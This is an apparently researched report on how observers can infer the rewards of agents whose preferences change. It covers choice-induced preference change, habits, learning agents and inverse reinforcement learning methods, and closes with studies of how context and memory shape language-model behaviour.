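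Economists continued to disagree about how much of the persistence in women's employment comes from lasting differences between women. According to *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models*, the earlier consensus was that these differences were very important, but Hyslop found in 1999 that they mattered substantially less once his model included random influences that persist from one period to the next. The conclusion therefore depends partly on what the observer assumes about influences they can't see.

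### Does choosing something make people like it more?

Psychologists have had a parallel dispute about an experiment that Jack Brehm published in 1956. In the usual version, participants rate or rank a set of items, choose between two that they placed close together, and then rate or rank the set again. On average, the chosen item rises and the rejected one falls, which psychologists call the spreading of alternatives. For decades they took it as evidence that people adjust their preferences to fit their choice because they feel uncomfortable about rejecting something good.

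Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that the same spreading can appear when preferences never change. In their example, a person rates an apple, a banana and a cherry equally, chooses the apple over the banana, and then chooses between the banana and the cherry. If the person has slight preferences that the ratings missed, three rankings fit the first choice: apple, banana, cherry; apple, cherry, banana; and cherry, apple, banana. Only the first puts the banana above the cherry, so if all rankings were equally likely to begin with, a third of people should choose the banana, even though choosing has changed nothing. In an experiment of this kind, four-year-olds chose the previously rejected item 37 per cent of the time. The experimenters had compared this with 50 per cent and concluded that rejecting an item made children like it less.

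To measure how much spreading arises without any effect of choice, Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank fifteen art prints twice. Half chose between their 7th- and 9th-ranked prints before the second ranking, and half chose after it. Among those who chose after it, the print they would later pick had already gained an average of 1.75 places on the one they would reject. Among those who chose before it, the gain was 2.20 places, and the difference was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, 100 students knew that they would receive the print they chose. The gain was 0.94 places for those who chose after the second ranking and 1.94 for those who chose before it, a difference close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

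Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof. Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the proof is incorrect as stated, although it holds in a particular case. One weak step is the assumption that the average gap between two items stays the same from the first rating to the second. Items rated apart partly by chance tend to move back together, which works against spreading. But the art-print experiments, which found spreading before the choice that was supposed to cause it, do not rely on the proof.

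Later researchers looked for ways to make the choice uninformative. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, describe an experiment in which people believed they were choosing between holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two milliseconds. The screen showed only nonsense strings, so the choices could not reflect existing preferences. Participants still came to prefer the destinations they thought they had chosen, but showed no such change when a computer chose for them.

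Researchers usually report the size of the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. An older meta-analysis of conventional experiments gave 0.61. Izuma and Murayama found only 0.26 in four studies that dealt with the objection, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) now provides the best estimate. It combined 43 such studies with 2,191 participants, obtained 0.40, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and found no evidence that publication bias explained the result. Choosing seems to change preferences, but by less than the original experiments suggested.

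The effect may not extend to every kind of choice. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) offered people paid choices between lotteries. They first paired each target lottery with one that was, at random, either obviously better or obviously worse, so nearly everyone chose as intended. Participants then chose between each target and a new lottery, in eight pairs. Those who had earlier chosen the targets picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times. This is good evidence that selecting an option does little to change preferences when its payoffs are clear. We can't infer much from it about difficult choices, since nobody has to justify turning down a plainly worse lottery.

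The difficulty of a choice also doesn't reliably show whether preferences have changed. According to *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, spreading is particularly high after difficult choices, as expected if people were justifying their choices. But Izuma and Murayama reproduced this pattern in a simulation where true preferences stayed fixed. An easy choice adds little to what the first ratings had already shown, so it produces little artificial spreading.

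In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, participants made a long series of choices from a limited set of items. The best explanation of their later choices was that an item's value rose each time they chose it and fell each time they rejected it. If this effect is real, observers who learn rewards by asking people to compare options may change the preferences they are measuring.

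### Repeating an action without liking it more

A person may repeat an action simply because they did it last time. Psychologists and economists have proposed models of this tendency, sometimes called decision inertia, in which the past action adds to the probability of repeating it but not to its value. In a simple version with coffee and tea,

ln[P(coffee) / P(tea)] = v(coffee) − v(tea) + k

after a coffee, and the same with −k after a tea. The values v stay fixed, and k measures the pull of repetition.

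Suppose that tea is worth 0.5 more than coffee and k is 1.5. After a coffee, the log odds of choosing coffee are 1, so the person chooses it 73 per cent of the time. After a tea, the log odds are −2, so the person chooses coffee 12 per cent of the time. An observer who looks only at mornings that follow a coffee will infer that coffee is worth 1 more than tea, which reverses the true preference. An observer who pools a long record will overestimate the preference for tea, because repetition exaggerates the advantage of the preferred drink. The person drinks coffee on 31 per cent of mornings, which implies that tea is worth 0.81 more rather than 0.5.

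Someone's choices might suggest that coffee is worth 1 more than tea to them after a coffee and 2 less after a tea. If the observer knows that the person's values are fixed and that repetition adds the same amount to the apparent value of either drink, then the true difference in value is the average of 1 and −2, or −0.5, and the strength of repetition is half the distance between them, or 1.5. But someone whose tastes really change could make the same choices, if coffee were worth 1 more to them after a coffee and tea 2 more after a tea. Replacing that person's second coffee with tea would make them worse off by 1, while the person with fixed values would be better off by 0.5.

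Choices between the two drinks cannot show which description is right, so the observer needs other evidence. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* varied both the value of abstract images and how often people chose them during training, then asked participants to rate the images again. If frequent choice alone had made an image more attractive, participants should have rated it higher. Their ratings of ten images that never appeared in the tasks provided an estimate of how reliable the ratings were.

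### Learning about a reward that stays fixed

In the models of learning, the agent's reward never changes, but the agent has to find out what it is. Someone new to a café may order coffee more often each week because they are discovering that they have always liked that kind of coffee. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study what an observer can infer from two kinds of learner.

A no-regret learner, described in the first section, is defined by its results. Its regret, the total shortfall from the best available reward, may keep growing, but more slowly than the number of choices. For example, if regret is at most 10 after 100 choices and at most 100 after 10,000, the average loss per choice is at most 0.1 at the first point and at most 0.01 at the second.

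At each step, a Boltzmann learner estimates every action's reward and chooses by applying the noisy-choice formula to those estimates. The estimates approach the true rewards quickly enough for the average error to shrink to zero, but the noise in its choices remains. If coffee is worth one unit more than tea and β is 1, the learner will still choose tea 27 per cent of the time however much it learns.

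This noise lets the observer recover the sizes of the rewards. As in the example of the hundred mornings, the observer takes the share of choices that went to each action so far and uses logarithms to convert the shares into rewards. The observer must know β, fix the sum of the rewards, and have seen every action at least once. If the learner's total error grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of choices, then with high probability the observer's total error grows no faster than roughly √(T · log T). The observer's average error therefore goes to zero, even though the record includes the learner's early mistakes.

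The guarantee is weaker for a more reliable learner, because such a learner chooses the worse action less often. With a reward difference of one, raising β from 1 to 5 cuts the probability of choosing the worse action from 27 per cent to 0.7 per cent. The part of the error bound that comes from limited data then becomes about eight times as large.

No method can guarantee recovery of the sizes of a no-regret learner's rewards. The proof uses a learner that always picks the same action, say coffee. This learner has no regret if coffee is worth 1 and tea 0, or if both are worth ½. Since it behaves identically in the two cases, the observer must make the same guesses in both. The two reward functions differ by ½ for each drink, so in at least one case the observer's error averages ¼ or more per period, no matter how long the observer watches.

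In both cases coffee is a best action, and the observer can learn this kind of information. As an earlier section explained, copying the learner's latest action loses at most one unit more than the learner does in a single recurring situation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend this result to several situations, with one extra unit of loss for each, but the extension requires mistakes to be reversible. Suppose that two doors lead to rooms with no exit, and that one room gives a reward of 1 in every period while the other gives nothing. A learner that enters the right room immediately has no regret, but an imitator that has to choose at the same moment may pick the wrong door and lose a unit in every later period.

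Someone whose taste for coffee changes with experience and eventually stops changing can satisfy the definition of a Boltzmann learner, if the observer treats their final taste as the true reward and their earlier tastes as mistaken estimates of it. The method will recover the final taste accurately, but the observer cannot tell whether the person was learning about a taste they already had or developing a new one.

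The agent's responses to outcomes give better evidence. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* considers an agent choosing between two actions, each of which can produce an apple or a banana. If both actions are equally likely to produce either fruit, an agent that knows this has no reason to prefer one action, so its choices reveal nothing about its taste in fruit. A learner that tends to repeat an action after getting an apple reveals that it likes apples. An agent that merely repeats itself would also do so after a banana, so an observer can distinguish the two by comparing the agent's choices after each fruit.

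In the same paper's simulations on a small grid with 25 possible reward functions, an observer who treated a learner as already fully informed gave the true function a probability only slightly above the 4 per cent that a random guess would give. An observer who assumed that the agent was learning, even with the wrong details, inferred the reward function well in most cases.

The inference was worst for the earliest attempts, and the paper cites this as support for letting people practise before researchers collect data. That makes sense if practice only improves their knowledge of the task. If it also changes what they want, researchers would record preferences that the practice created.

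### Randomising the first choice and repeating the path

An observer can tell some of these explanations apart by intervening. Suppose a coin toss determines which option each person takes first. In the population with fixed tastes, half will pick A next, whichever option they were assigned. In the population with habits, 82 per cent of those assigned A will pick it next, against 18 per cent of those assigned B. Randomisation also separates the two kinds of urn that could not be told apart from any record. If the urns change, the probability of red is 2/3 after an assigned red draw and 1/3 after an assigned black draw, but if they don't, it is 1/2 in both cases.

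Being assigned an option may not have the same effect as choosing it. In the four experiments of *The influence of reward and loss outcomes after free- and forced-tasks*, participants were less likely to switch away from a task they had chosen than from one they had been assigned. This could mean that the chosen task was more often the one they preferred, which an observer can check by comparing free and forced trials on the same task. But if choosing encourages repetition, an experiment that assigns the first action will underestimate the effect of choosing on later choices. Alós-Ferrer and Granic's method of making one option obviously better lets people choose for themselves, although it rules out difficult choices.

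Random assignment cannot separate a change in taste from learning, because someone assigned coffee finds out what it is like. An observer can erase a software agent's whole history by restoring its original notes, but this does not separate the two either. If the agent's behaviour returns to where it started, the history mattered, but the erased notes may have contained facts, habits or both. For people, a long break from the option is more informative. A coffee drinker's habit fades during a year without coffee, but someone who has learnt that they like coffee will probably remember.

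To use such a break, the observer has to record both the path behaviour takes to its steady state and the steady state itself. *Heterogeneity and Dynamic Dependence in Panel Analysis of Individual Behavior* (2022) found that a health shock by itself had only temporary effects on whether Australians worked, and that the long-run outcome did not depend on where they started. An observer who arrived after these effects had faded would see no sign that past events had mattered.

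The restaurant customer from an earlier section shows how purchases made before behavior settles can help an observer. The 60 meals the customer settled on suggested a weight of two-thirds, but the true weight was one half. If the observer knows the form of the model and that the customer started with no habit, they can work out the true weight from the first purchase, 45 meals costing half of the customer's income. The second purchase, 56.25 meals, is a quarter larger than the first, which implies that half of each period's meals become a need in the next.

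A customer who was gradually learning how much they liked restaurant meals could produce the same sequence. But if the restaurants closed for one period and then reopened, the person with the habit would start again at 45 meals, while the learner would remember what the meals were like and return immediately to about 60.

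## Does letting the reward depend on history solve the problem?

A fixed reward can explain a self-changing agent if the preference state counts as part of the situation, a possibility the first section set aside. No ranking of drinks explained the person who chose among tea, coffee and water, but the table of what each drink was worth after each other drink is a fixed reward function of this kind, and it explains that person's choices completely.

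In 2021, Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the present situation. A simple case is the earlier example of someone who ranks both tea all day and coffee all day above the mixed plans. A reward that also depends on the morning's drink can express that ranking by giving 1 in the afternoon for repeating that drink.

The trouble is that a reward over unrestricted histories can explain anything.

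### A reward that fits every policy

For any deterministic policy, however odd, there is a history-dependent reward that makes it optimal at every discount factor. After each possible history, the reward is 1 for the action the policy picks and 0 for every other action. An agent that follows the policy earns 1 at every step, which is the most any agent could earn. For policies that choose at random, the logarithmic reward from the first section serves the same purpose.

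A habitual coffee drinker maximises some history-dependent reward, and so does someone who picks drinks by the digits of π. We therefore learn nothing about an agent by finding such a reward. Nor does it help us predict the agent's choices. If a person chooses between two drinks on each of ten mornings, 1,023 different histories could precede a choice. An observer who follows one person sees ten of them, and has no basis for setting the reward after the other 1,013.

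A small preference state makes the claim testable. Suppose that only the latest drink matters, and that the observer knows it was coffee. Leaving ties aside, the person always makes the same choice after a coffee and the same choice after a tea. Only three records are then possible for the next ten mornings: coffee every day, tea every day, or alternation starting with tea. Any of the other 1,021 records would refute the model. The more of the past h contains, the fewer records can refute it. The update rule must also be simple, because a single number can encode a complete history in its digits.

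The observer can also check what happens after a reset. If they restore a software agent's original notes, a model in which h is the notes predicts that the agent will behave as it did in its first session. A reward over complete histories makes no such prediction, because a history that includes the restoration is a new one. For the unanticipating coffee drinker in the first section, the update rule implies that two mornings without coffee are enough to end a full habit, which the observer can test within days.

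### An acquired taste or withdrawal?

A new environment is a harder test, because rewards that fit the same behaviour in one environment can differ in another. Rawat and Rust describe exactly how. Attach any number Φ to each situation, and add to the reward for each action

δ · (expected Φ of the next situation) − Φ of the present situation

Researchers call this potential shaping. Each step adds a number for the situation it leads to, and the next step subtracts that number. Along any path these numbers cancel, except the one for the starting situation, which the agent cannot affect. An anticipating agent therefore makes the same choices as before.

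When h is part of the situation, Φ can depend on the habit. In this illustration, the latest drink determines the habit. Both people foresee its effects and give each day 0.9 times the weight of the day before.

| Reward for | Acquired taste | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, when used to coffee | 1 | 0.8 |
| Tea, when used to coffee | 0 | −2 |
| Coffee, when used to tea | −1 | 0.8 |
| Tea, when used to tea | 0 | 0 |

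The right-hand column comes from applying Φ = 2 for someone used to coffee and Φ = 0 for someone used to tea to the left-hand column. The person with the acquired taste dislikes coffee until they get used to it, while the person with withdrawal has always enjoyed coffee the same amount but suffers on a day without it. When later rewards are included, coffee beats tea for both people by 2.8 if they are used to coffee and by 0.8 if they are used to tea. They therefore make the same choices, and under the noisy-choice formula they make each choice with the same probability.

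Now suppose the café replaces its coffee with a decaffeinated version that tastes the same but creates no habit. Someone used to tea who would have had to acquire the taste gets −1 from every cup, with no improvement later, and so orders tea. Someone with the withdrawal rewards gets 0.8 and orders the decaf. An observer who had inferred the wrong column would predict the wrong drink, and could not have discovered the mistake from the old café's records.

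Economists usually choose between such rewards with an anchor, an action whose reward they take as known in every situation. The anchor, together with the agent's discount factor and beliefs, determines all the other rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction in which Lee and colleagues assumed that a reader who stops reading gets zero reward from then on. Rawat and Rust also warn that a model with the wrong anchor can fit the data perfectly and still mispredict what happens after a change. This mistake is easy to make with habits. An observer who sets the reward for tea to 0 in every state infers the acquired taste, because that anchor rules out withdrawal.

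Watching the same person with ordinary coffee and with decaf would settle the matter. The first section's objection to combining data from two environments was that the agent may acquire different preferences in each. That objection is weaker if the reward includes h, because someone with a given habit should then have the same preferences in both environments. Differences in how the environments change the habit are even useful. But this depends on the observer having chosen the right h.

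### How little behaviour reveals about foresight

So far the observer has known that the person looks ahead, and by how much. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, consider an observer who lacks that knowledge. The people they study discount the future at a steady rate, may give extra weight to the present, and correctly foresee their own later choices. If the reward for one action is set to 0 throughout, then for any discount factor and any extra weight on the present, exactly one reward function for the other actions reproduces the observed choice probabilities.

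The theorem allows a discount factor of zero, so it covers an agent that ignores the future. If the observer places no other restriction on the reward, every degree of foresight fits a record from one environment equally well.

The announced price rise in an earlier section avoided this problem because it affected only the agent's future. Abbring and colleagues show that two restrictions of this kind usually narrow the possible discount factors to a few. In finite samples, though, the data mostly reveal the weight on the next period, which is the product of the discount factor and the present-bias factor. A present-bias factor of 0.7 and a discount factor of 0.95 give the next period a weight of 0.665, as do a present-bias factor of 0.95 and a discount factor of 0.7. The weight on the period after that is 0.63 in the first case and 0.47 in the second. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking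 instead for people who choose to restrict their own future options, as some of the phone users did.

Knowing exactly how someone discounts is not always enough. In an example from Skalse and Abate's paper on discounting, a person can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefits (30). Going home gives 0. The person divides a reward one step away by 2 and a reward two steps away by 3. At the outset, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it beats going home. Once they have paid, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they would rather go home. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees the change of preference and never buys it.

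Skalse and Abate prove that, even with unlimited data, we can't infer from such people's behaviour what they would do if they discounted consistently. In nearly any environment where actions affect what follows, every reward can be replaced by another that produces the same behaviour in such a person but a different best plan under consistent discounting. The exception is when the consistent discount factor equals the weight the person gives to the next step, which is ½ in the gym example. The two coffee drinkers show how this can happen. They behave alike when tomorrow has a weight of 0.9, but at a weight of 0.4 the person who must acquire the taste would stay with tea and the other would still drink coffee.

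The gym-goer's preferences change as time passes, whatever they did before, so the change is not due to habit. But an agent with a habit may also discount this way, and an observer then faces both problems.

### Small errors in the model

In practice the observer's assumptions will be slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the resulting error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the inferred reward and the true one rank all policies alike. They show that even a tiny error in the discount factor can lead to a distance of about 0.5 or more, which they call very large. So can a tiny error about how the environment responds to actions. For an agent that plans over its own habit, the habit's update rule is part of that response, so a slight mistake about how fast the habit fades may matter a great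 deal. A mistake about how noisy the agent's choices are does not affect the ranking.

Potential shaping explains why such small errors can matter. Suppose Φ is 1,000 rather than 2 for someone used to coffee. A first cup then gives a reward of 899, and a day of tea after it gives −1,000. At a discount factor of 0.9, having one cup and going back to tea is worth 899 − 900 = −1, the same as for the person with the acquired taste. An observer who assumes 0.9 could therefore infer this extreme reward as easily as the moderate one. But if the true discount factor is 0.89, the extreme reward makes the single cup worth 899 − 890 = 9 rather than −1.

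These theorems show that an observer who allows any reward has no guarantee of accuracy, but they describe the worst case and don't show how large the errors usually are. An observer who ruled out such huge, nearly cancelling rewards would avoid this example. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of rewards for this reason, but point out that the set must still contain the true reward.

A more basic problem is that the observer may not know how the agent turns its reward into choices. The same paper cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can learn both the reward and the behavioural model from a single dataset by looking for the simplest joint explanation. Someone who always orders coffee may like coffee and pick the best option, or like tea and pick the worst option, and the two explanations are about equally simple. Most people would reject the second because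 of what they believe about people in general, not because of this person's orders. It is harder to tell whether the person likes coffee or just tends to repeat yesterday's order, because both are common.

### How to estimate a history-dependent reward

Given these limits, an observer can still proceed as follows.

1. **Choose the preference state and its update rule.** For coffee, h can be a number between 0 and 1 that moves a fraction λ of the way towards 1 after each coffee and towards 0 after each tea. The first section used λ = ½. Recording should begin at a known state, such as after a long break, or the observer has to estimate the starting value too.
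2. **Compute the choice probabilities twice.** Let coffee be worth θ₀ + θ₁h more than tea. For an unanticipating agent, hold h at its present value and put this difference straight into the noisy-choice formula. For an anticipating agent, first work out the value of reaching each later habit, add the discounted value to the reward for each drink, and then apply the formula.
3. **Maximise the likelihood.** Multiply the probabilities of all the choices the person actually made, and search for the values of λ, θ₀ and θ₁ that make the product largest. Rawat and Rust describe the usual method for the anticipating agent, which solves the whole planning problem again for each set of values it tries. The unanticipating version skips this step.
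4. **Intervene, and compare the two versions.** Keep the estimates fixed and see which version better predicts the choices people make after the intervention.

The anticipating version needs an assumption about what the agent believes. Rawat and Rust explain that economists normally assume "rational expectations", meaning that the agent has correct beliefs about the consequences of its actions. If the situation includes the habit, this means assuming that people know how their own tastes will develop. Methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without an explicit model of the environment, implicitly make the same assumption.

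An example shows why the last step is necessary. Suppose the latest drink determines the habit and, in a long record, people choose coffee on 73 per cent of mornings when their latest drink was coffee and 27 per cent when it was tea. Tea is worth 0 in either state, and the anticipating version uses a discount factor of 0.9.

| | Unanticipating | Anticipating |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for coffee, when used to coffee | 1 | 0.1 |
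| Reward for coffee, when used to tea | −1 | −1.9 |
| Chance of coffee on the last morning, when used to coffee | 73% | 52% |
| Chance of coffee on the last morning, when used to tea | 27% | 13% |

Both versions reproduce the record perfectly. In the anticipating version, being used to coffee at the start of tomorrow is worth 1 more than being used to tea. Each cup of coffee therefore brings a future benefit of 0.9, so its immediate reward must be 0.9 lower than in the other version to produce the same choices.

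The observer then tells people that this is their last morning before they move somewhere with neither drink. This removes the future benefit, so the two versions now predict different choices. If 70 out of 100 people used to coffee choose it that morning, the result is about 450 times as likely under the unanticipating version. With a narrower formula for the reward, the observer might have had reason to favour one version even before the announcement, but only as far as they could trust the formula.

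Models of this general kind can pass such tests. Rawat and Rust cite two field experiments, one studied by Todd and Wolpin and the other by Lee and colleagues, in which a model estimated on the control group accurately predicted the treatment group's behavior.

### Algorithms for animals that switch goals

Several recent algorithms carry out parts of this procedure, mostly on animal behaviour. An early one, dynamic IRL, represents an animal's reward as a smoothly changing mixture of a few maps of desirable places. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) explains that these changes were meant to capture the effects of fatigue, satiation and curiosity. That paper proposes HIQL, in which the animal instead switches abruptly between intentions, each with its own reward. The chance of a switch depends only on the current intention, so an animal that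 has just started looking for water is as likely to stop as one that has been looking for an hour.

SWIRL (Ke and colleagues, 2025) partly removes this restriction. According to *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026), SWIRL lets the chance of a switch depend on where the animal is, and lets the reward depend on recent history. It includes history by treating each sequence of recent locations as a separate situation. In a maze with 127 locations, remembering two gives 16,129 situations, and remembering three would give about two million.

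PRISM, the method of Sheng and colleagues, replaces this list with a recurrent neural network, which summarises the history so far in a fixed number of values and updates them at each step. The network uses these values to compute a weight for each intention. The algorithm alternates between two calculations. It first estimates the probability that each recorded step came from each intention. If the network gives "water" a weight of ¼ and "home" ¾, and the action taken has a probability of 0.8 under "water" and 0.2 under "home", then the probability that the step came from "water" is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.15), or 57 per cent. The algorithm then re-estimates each intention's reward, counting each step in proportion to these probabilities, and adjusts the network so that its weights match them more closely.

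Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on simulated data for which they knew the true rewards. An agent on a five-by-five grid heads for one corner but may give up and return to the opposite one. A hidden frustration counter rises by one each time the agent meets a barrier. Each point adds 15 percentage points to the chance that the agent switches goals, up to a maximum of 90 per cent, and the counter resets to zero after a switch. Across 1,024 simulated journeys, PRISM predicted held-out actions better than HIQL and three methods that assume a single reward. HIQL predicted actions almost as well as PRISM, but its estimates of the values behind the agent's behaviour after it gave up were less accurate. So even in a simple simulation, two models with similar predictions can imply different rewards.

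The main test used ten thirsty mice that explored a dark maze for seven hours. One end of the maze supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds. With three intentions, PRISM recovered reward maps that the researchers labelled water, home and explore, consistent with SWIRL's. Its log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, against −0.73 for SWIRL with a memory of two. If these are averages per step, as their size suggests, PRISM typically assigned a probability of about 52 per cent to the mouse's actual move, and SWIRL about 48 per cent.

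This comparison may be unreliable. The network's input at each step consists of the mouse's location and the action it took there. If the test score uses the weights computed from that input, the network has already received the action it is scored on predicting. The preference state is also large. The researchers estimate that the network has about 50,000 adjustable parameters, and the mouse data contain 119,000 steps, so the result depends heavily on the held-out test being fair.

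It is also unclear whether the mice's preferences changed. A mouse whose desire for water stayed constant would still have reason to leave the port after a drink, because no more would come for 90 seconds. The 127 locations don't indicate whether water is available, so an algorithm given only locations and actions can mistake a change in water availability for a change in the mouse's preferences.

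### Rewards with a built-in memory

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) uses a single reward function that depends on past events. It tracks those events with a reward machine, which has a few internal states and moves between them when certain events occur. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, an agent has to bring coffee to an office. Reaching the office earns a reward only if the machine's state records that the agent has picked up coffee. In this report's terms, the machine's state is h, and the rule for moving between states is f.

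The algorithm starts with a random machine and repeatedly proposes changes to it. It always accepts a change that makes the machine more probable given the recorded behaviour and the prior, and sometimes accepts one that makes it less probable, to avoid getting stuck. The prior favours machines that seldom change state and seldom give a reward. With three states, for example, an event is three times as likely to leave the machine in its current state as to move it to any particular other state. Such a prior penalises the trivial reward, which needs a new state for every history.

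| Task | States in the machine | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge without getting wet or burnt | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deliver coffee | 3 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Deliver weak or strong coffee | 4 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner did better than the expert in two tasks because only the expert made random mistakes. These results show that the inferred machines captured what mattered in each task. But Topper and colleagues gave the algorithm the correct number of states and the list of possible rewards, and tested the learner in the same gridworld that the demonstrations came from. The experiments therefore don't show whether the inferred reward would carry over to a different environment.

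The coffee delivery also shows that one record can fit two descriptions. A method like PRISM could divide it into an intention to fetch coffee and an intention to reach the office, but the agent wanted the same thing throughout. Sheng and colleagues applied PRISM to robot arms operated by people and found phases of approaching, grasping, carrying and idling, though someone moving a cup with a robot arm presumably wants the cup moved in all of them. To show that preferences changed, an observer would need a case where the agent gives up a goal that it could still achieve and that would have earned it a reward under its earlier preferences.

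### Foresight and causes in these methods

PRISM and the reward-machine method make opposite assumptions about whether an agent foresees changes in what it wants. PRISM plans for each intention as if it will last forever, so the modelled mouse looks ahead through the maze but never expects to want something else. Topper and colleagues' expert plans through every change in the machine's state, so it fetches the coffee in order to make the office worth visiting. Neither paper compares the two assumptions by fitting both to the same data. As the example of the last morning showed, the wrong assumption can distort the inferred reward without making the fit any worse.

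The methods also don't identify what causes a preference to change. HIQL treats switches as random. PRISM's network can respond to the animal's actions, but an action that predicts a switch need not have caused it. A mouse may head home because it drank, because it has been away a long time, or because something outside the maze disturbed it. The cause matters for a self-changing agent because, if an outside event caused the change, different actions would not have led to different preferences.

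Psychologists have a standard design for such questions, called a yoked control. In the labyrinth, one mouse would earn water by going to the port, and a second mouse would receive the same amount at the same moments, wherever it was. If both then headed home equally often, the water would explain the switch. If only the first mouse did, the cause would be something about going to get the water, such as the effort or the place where the mouse ended up.

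## Do language-model agents change their own later preferences through context and memory?

Much of what past events leave behind in a language-model agent is text that anyone can read, whereas an observer of a mouse has to guess. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, normally stay fixed while the agent works, and only its input changes.

A model writes text in small pieces, computing each one from a context that includes the pieces before it. In the notation used so far, this context is h, and within a session the update rule f adds the latest output to it, along with any reply from a user or software tool. When the session ends, the context is lost unless the agent has kept notes. If it has, f is harder to write down, because the model decides what to record, reword or delete. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a feedback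 loop in which errors can build up. For example, an agent may distort a fact a little more each time it summarises its notes. The paper presents a conceptual framework, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) points out that a model with its original prompt and an empty memory receives the same input as it did at the start. Any lasting change must therefore be in the stored text.

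Here, a model's preference means a stable pattern in its choices, with no claim that it experiences anything. Earlier text can affect a model's behaviour without changing its preferences. For example, the software agent from the first section noted that its project uses a particular testing library. If it picks that library again because of the note, it may only be doing what it infers its user wants. If the note is wrong and the agent's code fails as a result, that is an error rather than a changed preference. Better evidence of a changed preference would be the agent choosing the same library for a new project that the note doesn't cover, when another would work as well.

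### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The best-controlled evidence from within a session concerns mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. A model with 99 per cent accuracy on every turn would have an even chance of completing about 69 turns without a mistake. Qwen3-32B, the best performer, had a less than even chance of completing 15.

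Accuracy on individual turns fell as the session went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early error did not by itself make later turns count as wrong. To test whether the growing length of the context caused the fall, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100 after an error-free history, but wrong answers still made them less accurate.

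Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. With this "thinking" mode on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The difficulty of each step also seems to matter. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a counter that only went up by one stayed accurate, unlike the running total in Sinha and colleagues' study.

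*Pigeonholing* (2026) includes tests with mistakes the model made itself and controlled tests with mistakes that researchers planted to look like the model's own. One measure compares a model's scores on each problem with and without mistakes in its history. A high correlation means the model still does best on the problems it originally found easiest. For Gemma 2 9B, on 50 hard science questions, the correlation was 0.30 after two planted mistakes and about zero after ten. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, on spatial puzzles, it was 0.73 after two. These correlations don't measure how far accuracy fell, but they suggest that planted mistakes can cause a model to fail even on problems it normally solves.

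All of this is accumulated error, because the running total has one right answer on each turn. In the noisy-choice formula, a growing error rate looks more like a fall in β than a change in the model's preferences. But Sinha and colleagues suggest an explanation that could apply more widely. Training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. By the same logic, a record of choosing one option could make a model choose it again, much like the decision inertia described earlier, though their experiment doesn't test this.

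### Writing an essay and then giving an opinion

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, came closer to measuring preferences. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. They then introduced the next task as unrelated and asked the model to rate Putin on four seven-point scales, telling it to use its broad knowledge and ignore the essay. Across 150 runs, compared with the control runs, the ratings were about one standard deviation higher after a favourable essay and about one lower after a critical essay.

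In a second study, with 900 runs, half the prompts told GPT-4o which essay to write. The other prompts said it could choose freely, but one kind would be more useful because the researchers already had more of the other. This is a standard instruction in human experiments on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people are thought to feel when their actions conflict with their attitudes. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall mean.

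| Essay | No choice | Nominal choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Control | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

Writing an assigned essay shifted the ratings by 0.95 in one direction and 0.81 in the other, compared with the control runs in the same column. With a nominal choice, the shifts were about a third larger, at 1.24 and 1.09.

Most of the shift therefore occurred without any choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may be what they call a context window effect, in which favourable text makes later text more favourable, but they argue that this wouldn't explain why offering a choice made a difference. GPT-4o might have written better essays when given a choice, so they had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays for quality and for how positive they were about Putin. Controlling for these ratings did not noticeably reduce the effect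 of choice. They conclude that GPT-4o has developed an analogue of a human self.

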